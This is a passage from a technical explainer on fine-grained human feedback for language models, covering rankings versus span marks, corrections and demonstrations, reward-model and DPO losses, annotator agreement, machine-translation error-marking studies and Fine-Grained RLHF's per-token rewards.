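# Fine-grained feedback and demonstrations as human preference data

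## What annotators are asked for and how a reward model uses it

Human preference data are people's judgements of what a language model writes. Developers collect them to train the model towards answers that people approve of. Before that training, the model predicts which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next in a text, and it has learned its habits, including bad ones, from a very large amount of human writing. To change those habits, developers usually show an annotator two or more complete responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. This judgement, called a whole-response ranking, takes little effort to give but doesn't record the annotator's reason.

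Annotators can do more than rank responses. They can highlight the wrong part of a response (span marking), judge each step of a worked solution (step labels), or rate a response separately on qualities such as correctness and verbosity (attribute scores). They can also fix the response (a correction) or write the one they wanted from scratch (a demonstration). Whether the extra detail is worth paying for depends largely on what the training procedure can do with it.

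### The pipeline, with InstructGPT as the reference case

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the version that later work usually takes as its starting point. A team at OpenAI made it by retraining GPT-3 on the judgements of about 40 contractors. The model is long obsolete, but few later ones have such complete published figures.

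The contractors first wrote demonstrations, one answer for each of the 12,725 prompts in the training set. The team then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The answers were mostly short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts the contractors had made up and 88 on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

For each of 33,207 training prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine responses, with ties allowed. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The full set therefore contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the team dropped. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking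 at once.

The contractors also gave every response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up information or failed to follow the instruction. The formula that trains the reward model uses only the order in which they ranked the responses. So even in the reference case for whole-response ranking, annotators gave finer judgements than the reward model was trained on.

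The third stage needs no new labels. The model writes responses to another 31,144 prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty at every token keeps the model close to its SFT version, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. After this training, the contractors preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

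Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking people to rank answers instead of writing more good ones, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Rankings are still expensive in bulk, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as small. Developers mostly train on relative judgements, and Lambert lists fine-grained feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail.

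### The arithmetic of one comparison

InstructGPT's reward model was itself a language model, of 6 billion parameters, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write that number as $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect scores with choices, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

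Training then minimises the pairwise loss, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training increases the gap in both cases. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. For a ranking of K responses, the loss is the average over all its pairs.

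The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score means nothing on its own, and the InstructGPT team had to set the zero point by hand so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The preference data are also only relative. As Lambert points out, a "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives shown, and every response in the comparison may be wrong.

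*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by training the language model directly with the same pairwise loss. The method replaces $r(x,y)$ in that loss with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, a scaled measure of how much more probable the response is under the model in training, $\pi$, than under the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

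### One false sentence in six

Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and the model produces response A:

1. The Moon makes no light of its own.
2. The Sun lights the half of the Moon that faces it.
3. The Moon goes round the Earth about once a month.
4. As it does so, people on Earth see more or less of the lit half.
5. At new moon, the Earth's shadow covers the Moon.
6. At full moon, the whole lit half faces the Earth.

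Sentence 5 is false. The Earth's shadow covers the Moon in a lunar eclipse, which happens at full moon. At new moon, the lit half of the Moon faces away from the Earth.

In ranking, the annotator compares A with a response B, which is duller but true throughout, and prefers B. The training record contains the prompt, B as chosen and A as rejected, but doesn't mark sentence 5 as the error. The reward model needs many other pairs to learn that A lost because of its claim about the shadow rather than its length or tone. If the annotator had shared the misconception or cared more about style, the record would have listed A as chosen despite its false sentence.

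The same difficulty returns when the reward model's score goes into reinforcement learning. Working out which parts of a response earned or lost the reward is the problem of credit assignment. It is much older than language models: *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's remark of 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". For a language model the decisions are tokens. The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for this case, changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

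$$\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the score of the whole response, $b$ is a baseline such as the average score on that prompt, and the sum runs over the tokens $y_t$. If response A scores 0.4 against a baseline of 0.9, every token in it gets the same multiplier, −0.5. The update pushes down the five true sentences with the same weight as the false one.

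Giving every token in a response the same credit can still teach a model to avoid an error, but it needs more samples. Over many responses, the true sentences will appear in good answers as well as bad ones, so the updates to them will roughly cancel and the remaining update will fall on the error. PPO does somewhat better than plain REINFORCE because it trains a second network to predict the final score from each point in the response, which gives each token its own baseline. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that researchers still debate how good those predictions are. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs. An RLHF response in the InstructGPT era was about 500 tokens long, whereas a long mathematical solution can now exceed 30,000 tokens and an agent's work on a software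 task can exceed 100,000.

In span marking, the annotator highlights sentence 5 and tags it "false". The record contains the prompt, response A and a label for each sentence (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A reward model can learn from six labels where the ranking gave it one, and can then give a dense reward, meaning a reward at many points in the response. The annotator may have checked and passed an unmarked sentence or only skimmed it, and the record doesn't distinguish the two unless the instructions require a verdict on every sentence. The record also doesn't contain the right fact about new moons.

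In a correction, the annotator rewrites sentence 5 as "At new moon, the lit half faces away from the Earth" and leaves the rest alone. The record contains the prompt, the original and the edited version. Developers can fine-tune on the edited text as a demonstration, or use the two versions as a comparison, with the edited text chosen and the original rejected. If they train on the comparison with DPO, it compares the log-probabilities of the two texts. Sentences 1 to 4 are identical in both, so their contributions cancel exactly. Sentence 6 cancels only approximately, because it now follows a different sentence. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from the words the annotator changed, even though no one marked them.

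An annotator writing a demonstration doesn't need to read response A. The record consists of the prompt and a new answer, D, and SFT raises the probability of every token in D. The record has no rejected response, so the pairwise loss can't be computed unless the developer pairs D with a response the model wrote. Some methods do learn a reward model from demonstrations.

| Annotation | Training record | Information about sentence 5 |
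|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Prompt; chosen: B; rejected: A | None, except that A as a whole lost |
| Span marking | Prompt; A; sentence labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | Where the fault is and what kind, but not the right fact |
| Correction | Prompt; original: A; edited: A with a new sentence 5 | Where the fault is and what should replace it |
| Demonstration | Prompt; answer: D | None about A; the right fact, if D happens to cover new moons |

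### Measuring how far annotators agree

The quality of all these records depends on the annotators' judgements, which are usually checked by giving the same item to several people. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons it was trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time, about as well as one contractor predicts another's choices.

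Raw percentages mislead when one label is much commoner than the other, because two people who label at random will then agree most of the time. The remedy is a chance-corrected coefficient. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form of the best known one, kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

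Suppose two annotators check 100 sentences for false ones. Each marks five, and two of those are the same. They agree on those two and on the 92 sentences that neither marked, which makes 94%. But two people who each marked a random 5% would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of sentences. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. Suppose the same two people then compare 100 pairs of responses, each picking the left-hand response half the time, and agree on 73. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. The task with 94% agreement is the less reliable of the two. Artstein, writing on annotation in linguistics, gives an extreme case in which two annotators each mark 200 tokens in a text of 19,000, with none in common, and still agree that 98% of the text needs no mark. Agreement percentages for span marking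 and ranking are not comparable without this correction.

With more than two annotators, researchers mostly report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which rest on the same idea. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa for 5,651 pairs of long research reports, each judged by three experts. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. By the same calculation, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45 if ties were rare.

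Low agreement between annotators does not always mean the data is faulty. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement is a sensible test when annotators have a standard to converge on, such as a fact or the designers' own policy. When annotators stand in for a population with differing tastes, their disagreement may accurately reflect that population. Annotators should agree that the false sentence about the Moon is wrong, but they may differ on whether they prefer a chattier tone. A ranking of whole responses mixes these two kinds of judgment.

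### Noise in whole-response judgements

Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.47 after the researchers left out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they mostly picked the same one, with an average kappa of 0.68.

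People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, but 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction, and the researchers thought the slight preferences too unreliable for testing models.

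Part of the trouble may be that annotators don't read the whole response. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs and recorded which words annotators uncovered with the mouse. Three people judged each pair, earning $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.25). They skipped more words in the response they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). The skipped words clustered towards the end, where sentence 5 of the Moon answer is. The interface slows people down and may encourage skipping, so ordinary annotators could be more thorough.

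Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some labels record no preference at all. They examined cases in two public datasets where one person had scored identical or very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. Scores were inconsistent in 20% of these cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator gave the same exchange of hellos scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the second dataset, which asks how harmful a prompt is, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Because these are scores, many of them on contested subjects, they are only indirect evidence about rankings. They accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators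 would improve a reward model.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected without telling them. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many went on to praise the rejected response. Because the swap came after the choice, this does not mean that 91% of preference labels are worthless. The result is arguably more worrying for richer feedback, because it suggests that people can invent the reasons for a judgement after making it.

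Wu also measured how label noise affects a reward model by randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a growing share of the training pairs. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model (86 million parameters) and when 33% were wrong for a larger one (2 billion). Accuracy on held-out pairs, which developers normally watch, showed little of the early damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. If narrow score gaps correspond to slight human preferences, the most damaging errors were on the kind of comparisons that people in the repeat test answered almost at random.

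## Marking errors or correcting them: a machine translation study

Marks and corrections both show where a response went wrong. Marks are much quicker to make, so it matters how much a model learns from each. Machine translation is a good setting for comparing them because annotators can check a translation against the source text. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) reports the first study of training on marks made by real people. Earlier researchers had simulated marks by comparing a system's output with an independent human translation.

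Ten native German speakers with advanced English, most of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose one of the two methods for each sentence in a final 100. They saw the sentences one at a time, in the order of the talk, without the video or the full transcript. The work took 2 to 4.5 hours and paid €100.

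### Time and agreement

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths, the difference was 42 seconds, so marking must have taken very roughly 10 seconds a sentence and correcting 50. Correcting took 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. Kreutzer and colleagues overstate these differences, a factor of 5 in time and 20 in actions, when they conclude that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort. All the annotators corrected sentences before they marked any, so practice may explain part of the difference.

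The annotators agreed with one another less when marking errors (alpha = 0.201) than when correcting them (0.542), even though marking looks like the simpler job. They were also less consistent with themselves on repeated sentences when marking (0.522) than when correcting (0.820).

The result may be partly due to how the researchers computed agreement. Two people can correct the same error with different words, so the researchers needed a measure that worked for both marking and correcting. They reduced each annotation to the share of words in the sentence that the annotator had marked or edited, and calculated alpha on those shares.

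That number doesn't show which words the annotator marked. In one example from the study, the system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The word "dicker" is wrong because it means thick in the sense of fat, and a forest should be "dichter", or dense. If one annotator marks "dicker" and another marks "war", each has marked a fifth of the sentence, so they count as agreeing perfectly even though they disagree about what is wrong. If the second annotator marks "ein dicker Wald" instead, the shares are 0.2 and 0.6, which counts as a large disagreement even though both have found the same error. The figure of 0.201 therefore measures agreement on how much of a sentence is wrong, and agreement on which words are wrong could be higher or lower.

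A follow-up from the same group suggests that agreement on the marks could be higher. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark the same 43 sentences of software documentation. Alpha was 0.306 on the shares and 0.466 word by word. The sample is tiny and the text is of a different kind, but the result casts doubt on the earlier study's comparison between marks and corrections.

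### Over-editing and the errors that marks can't express

The corrections had a problem too, which Kreutzer and colleagues call over-editing: people changed things that weren't wrong. Annotators left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 3 out of 1,035 when correcting, and they edited more than twice as many words as they marked. In the forest sentence, one annotator replaced "dicker" with the right adjective but also rewrote "war" ("was") as "handelte sich um", a wordier phrase that adds nothing. Training a model on the corrected sentence doesn't distinguish the necessary change from the unnecessary one.

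Correcting also missed some errors. The system had garbled the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the corrected translation kept the mistake. The researchers found that errors that leave a sentence fluent tend to go uncorrected when a more obvious error is nearby.

Marks have a different limit, because an annotator can only mark words that appear in the translation. When the system translated "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife" and dropped "ordinarily", the annotator had no word to mark. Errors in word order pose a similar problem, since the words can all be right and only their order wrong.

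This probably explains why the annotators' choices contradicted their stated preferences. When free to choose, they marked 61.9% of sentences, yet six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and so paid more per hour. The policy they described most often was to mark a sentence when a word was wrong, which saved them from finding a replacement, and to correct it when something was missing or out of place. They also asked for a way to mark gaps and misplaced words, which they could already fix by correcting. But they didn't apply the policy uniformly. On sentences that several people saw, their choices of method agreed no better than chance (alpha = −0.008).

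### What the model learned from each

The researchers then used about 1,000 sentences of each kind to adapt the translation model, which had learned from general text, to TED talks. For corrections, training maximises the likelihood of the corrected sentence $y^*$ given the source $x$:

$$L_{\text{corrections}}=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the correction as the demonstration. For marks, training uses the model's own output $\hat y$ and gives each token a weight:

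$$L_{\text{marks}}=\sum_{t}\delta_t\log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}),\qquad \delta_t=\begin{cases}+0.5 & \text{if unmarked}\\ -0.5 & \text{if marked}\end{cases}$$

The second formula gives the same kind of update as REINFORCE, except that each token has its own weight. If an annotator marks "dicker", the weights for the forest sentence are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. Training makes "dicker" less likely but never shows the model the correct word, "dichter". The probability that "dicker" loses goes mostly to words that were already likely in that position, so the method works best when the correct word was already nearly as likely as the marked one.

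The study scored the results against human reference translations. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the reference, so higher is better. TER measures the editing needed to match the reference, so lower is better.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
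| Marks, weights 0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks, weights 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections, reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Marks, reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

All the gains were small. The full sets of marks and corrections tied on TER and BLEU, and corrections scored higher on METEOR. A fifth of the corrections took about as much annotation time as all the marks, and for equal annotation time, marks did better on two measures and equally well on the third. The marks' advantage appeared only after about five and a half hours of total annotation time. Penalising marked words (weights of 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones) helped slightly more than ignoring them (1 and 0).

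Human judges were a little less favourable to the model trained on marks. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each retrained model with the original model's versions. They preferred the model trained on corrections 49.1% of the time and the original 34.7%. For the model trained on marks, the figures were 43.0% and 36.4%. Kreutzer and colleagues emphasise that both models did at least as well as the original on about 65% of sentences, but the lead over the original was about 14 points for corrections and 7 for marks. With so few sentences, the difference between those leads could be noise.

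The last two rows of the table cast doubt on the hope that fine-grained labels will solve credit assignment. For these rows, the researchers discarded the location of the errors and gave every token in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked or edited. This did not reduce performance with corrections and reduced it very little with marks. Random marks did clearly worse than human ones, but they covered half of all words, more than people marked, so both the amount and the location of the errors were wrong. These results suggest that the model mostly learned from marks how bad a sentence was.

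### Training with Annotations

A thousand sentences may be too few for the location of errors to matter. Much larger collections exist because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has professional translators mark errors in the output of competing systems. They use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to give each error span a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error counts 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

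Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others’ Mistakes*, were the first to train a translation model directly on these spans. They used about 28,000 annotated English-to-German translations and 31,000 Chinese-to-English ones. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), changes the token-weighted objective in two ways.

One change concerns the penalty. For an error span with severity weight $w$, the loss is

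$$\text{loss}_{\text{span}}=-|w|\log(1-p_{\text{span}}),\qquad p_{\text{span}}=\prod_{t\in\text{span}}p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of each token given the text before it. This treats the span as a unit, so the model can lower its probability without penalising every token inside it. Suppose a translation wrongly ends "a blessing in disguise" and the model writes the last word as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The first is the mistake. Once the model has written "dis", "guise" is the right way to finish the word. Let their probabilities be 0.3 and 0.99. If the same loss applied to each token separately, its push on the token's raw score (the gradient before the model converts scores to probabilities) would equal the token's probability, so "guise" would get more than three times the push of "dis". With the span loss, the push is proportional to $1-p_t$, which is 0.7 for "dis" and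 0.01 for "guise". The penalty falls almost entirely on the right token, and nobody had to mark it more precisely.

The form of the loss matters too. Kreutzer and colleagues' negative weight lowers $\log p$, which has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing a word's probability down at full strength even when it is already near zero. With the loss $-\log(1-p)$, the push fades as $p$ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues tried both on error spans and found $-\log(1-p)$ much better in both language pairs.

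TWA's other change is to ignore all correct text after the first error. That text follows a mistake the improved model shouldn't make, so it may teach the model little about what to write instead. TWA uses ordinary likelihood training on correct tokens before the first error, and it still penalizes later error spans.

On English to German, the original model scored 4.20 on MetricX, an automatic measure where lower is better. Fine-tuning on all the translations lowered the score to 3.57, DPO on pairs built from the same annotations lowered it to 3.79, and TWA lowered it to 2.94. On Chinese to English, TWA (4.09) and DPO (4.07) were statistically indistinguishable on MetricX, but DPO did far worse on a second measure, COMET.

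Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly than the 2020 study whether it helps to know where the errors are. They added human reference translations to the training data and compared TWA with a version that penalised a whole translation if it contained any error. Knowing where the errors were clearly helped on English to German, where TWA scored 2.88 against 3.16 (lower is better), but barely helped on Chinese to English, where it scored 3.97 against 3.99. Discarding every translation with an error and fine-tuning on the rest came close to TWA in both language pairs (2.95 and 4.00).

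Surprisingly, most of the German gain came from ignoring the text after the first error. Without the references, TWA improved on plain fine-tuning by 0.63 points. Leaving the error tokens out of training contributed 0.09 of this, penalising them added 0.16, and ignoring the later text added the remaining 0.38. This last step needs only the position of the first error. It made no difference on MetricX for Chinese to English, and the researchers don't know why.

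No human judged these translations, and MetricX had been trained on the same annotated data. TWA also scored highest for English to German on COMET, which had not been trained on that data. The result seems real, but it comes from a 602-million-parameter model that was weaker than most of the systems whose output it trained on.

### Faster ways to collect error spans

MQM is expensive because it needs specialists who know its categories. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler protocol, ESA, that drops the categories. Annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. They can also tag missing text, an option Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators had asked for. A typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so an MQM segment cost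 nearly three times as much.

The score was worth collecting because it matched an independent set of expert MQM judgements better than a score computed from the same annotators' spans did. People evidently notice things about a translation that they don't mark, or that a fixed weight for each error doesn't accurately reflect.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) combined marking with comparison by showing annotators several translations of the same text side by side. With three translations at once, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Annotators also marked fewer errors (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9), which may explain some of the time saved. Time per marked error fell by only 13%.

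Speed may be the wrong goal for annotation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave professional linguists as long as they wanted to assess English-to-Russian translations. The linguists took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and found 4.66 errors in each, compared with 0.65 for WMT's own ESA annotators. They found 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had marked, whereas WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the linguists found. A third group also used ESA but spent longer than WMT's annotators, about two and a half minutes per segment, and found 3.34 errors in each. Since this group followed nearly the same protocol as WMT's annotators, most of the difference between the two must come from who the annotators were and how long they took.

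Missed errors matter more in training than in evaluation. Both training methods above treat unmarked words as correct, at least up to the first marked error, so the model learns to repeat the errors that annotators overlook.

### How far annotators agree on spans

Agreement on spans is harder to measure than agreement on rankings because annotators choose where each span begins and ends as well as how to label it. Most of the translation studies use an F1 score, which is twice the amount of text that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of the amounts each marked. F1 ignores text that neither annotator marked, which inflates raw agreement. The two annotators who checked 100 sentences in the earlier example would score 0.40, close to their kappa. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a version of Krippendorff's alpha that explicitly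 corrects for chance when annotators set the span boundaries themselves.

Even professionals agree poorly by these measures. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found character-level F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.35 for translators who regularly do MQM work. They then asked translators to review finished annotations. When translators reviewed their own work, they deleted only about a tenth of their marks but added 30% to 41% more. Agreement between people who had both done a second pass rose to at most 0.39. Much of the original disagreement was about errors that one person had missed, but most of the disagreement remained after the second pass.

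*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) used a more lenient test, counting a single shared character as a match. Agreement between people was still only 0.51 on MQM data and 0.45 on ESA data. It was lower for minor errors than for major ones, and just 0.20 for missing text, so a tag for omissions hasn't solved the problem of marking them. When Kocmi and colleagues had people repeat their own MQM annotations after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped.

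Language models can now do some of this marking. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors, and its marks scored a character-level F1 of only 0.19 against those of professionals. The four newer models that Almaghout and colleagues tested did better, but on most kinds of error they still agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. That study used only one prompt for each protocol, however, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) shows how much the design of the evaluator matters. Its best system, ORBIT, detects error spans as well as human experts at about a twentieth of the cost.

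## Marking error spans in long answers: Fine-Grained RLHF

A translated sentence is short, so a single score narrows down where its errors could be. In a paragraph-length answer, any of several claims could be responsible for a bad score, so marking the errors should be more useful. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this on question answering in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They had the same group of annotators mark errors in a model's answers and rank the answers, trained reward models on each kind of feedback, and compared the resulting language models.

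The questions came from ASQA, a set of factual questions with more than one possible answer. One example is "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden retired that year and Arthur Meighen succeeded him, so a good answer names both and explains the handover. The model was T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters and is small by current standards. It received Wikipedia passages containing the facts and had to select and combine them. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 human-written answers, it answered the other 2,853 training questions, and the annotators annotated those answers.

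### Three kinds of error and their units

The researchers set a qualification test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and chose 15 workers from about 70 submissions. For each question, a worker read the passages and one answer and looked for three kinds of error.

| Error category | What annotators marked | Unit the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in the answer | Clause |
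| Factuality | Text that the passages contradict or don't support | Sentence |
| Completeness | Sentences in the passages that the answer should have used | Whole answer |

Fine-Grained RLHF avoids the translators' difficulty with omissions by having annotators highlight missing information in the passages. They found something missing from 75% of answers. Of the spans they marked in the answers, 76% were relevance errors and 24% were factual errors. Those shares understate the factual errors, because annotators were told to ignore false facts in anything they had already marked as irrelevant.

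Wu and colleagues' reward models score relevance by clause, splitting sentences at commas and semicolons, and factuality by sentence, rather than scoring the exact spans people marked. They chose these units because when two people marked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they mostly agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence false. Raw spans can be noisy in other ways too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a manual check of 108 spans that people had marked in machine-written text found that 49 were correct, 31 were wrong and 17 had the wrong category. Scoring by clause or sentence hides disagreement about boundaries but can't correct a wrong category.

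### From marks to reward models

To train the relevance model, the researchers labelled a clause "has error" if a marked relevance span overlapped any part of it. They ignored relevance spans shorter than five words, which they judged trivial or marked by overly strict annotators. This gave 7,379 clauses with an error and 8,059 without. They applied the same overlap rule to factual errors at the sentence level, which gave 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without. They left sentences with only relevance marks out of the factuality data because nobody had fully checked their facts.

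The overlap rule discards some of the annotators' information. A thirty-word sentence with one wrong date gets the same label as a sentence that is entirely false.

Every reward model is a Longformer, a network that processes long texts but doesn't generate them. The relevance model's input is the question and the answer, with a separator token before each clause. At each separator, the model learns to predict whether the next clause has an error. The factuality model does the same for sentences, and its input also includes the passages. During reinforcement learning, each "no error" prediction gives a reward of +1 and each "has error" prediction gives −1, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it.

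The completeness model depends on corrections, which the annotators also wrote. After marking an answer, they edited it to fix everything they had marked. The researchers then built the training data automatically:

1. For each clause of the corrected answer, a program finds the passage sentence that shares the most words with it. Together these sentences are the information a complete answer should use.
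2. The language model writes four new answers to the same question, and the program matches their clauses to passage sentences in the same way.
3. When one new answer covers more of the required sentences than another, the program records it as the preferred one of the pair.

This gave 6,821 pairs, and the completeness model learned from them with the same pairwise loss as InstructGPT's reward model. No human compared the answers in these pairs. In a hand check of 50 matches, more than 90% were right. The matching works because the model that wrote the answers copied so much from the passages, and it would probably fail on a model that paraphrased them.

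### The reward at each token

The three models' outputs go into one reward for each token $y_t$:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ is the error category, $L_k$ is the number of segments the answer is divided into for that category, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each verdict becomes a reward at the end of its segment. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual KL penalty for drifting from the SFT model, with $\beta$ = 0.3.

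Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases, and the model answers: "The Moon goes round the Earth about once a month, and astronauts first walked on it in 1969. At new moon, the Earth's shadow covers it." The second clause is true but irrelevant, and the last sentence is false. If all the reward models judge correctly and the completeness score is −0.4, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

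| Reward falls on the last token of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon goes round the Earth about once a month, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| and astronauts first walked on it in 1969. | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| At new moon, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| the Earth's shadow covers it. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

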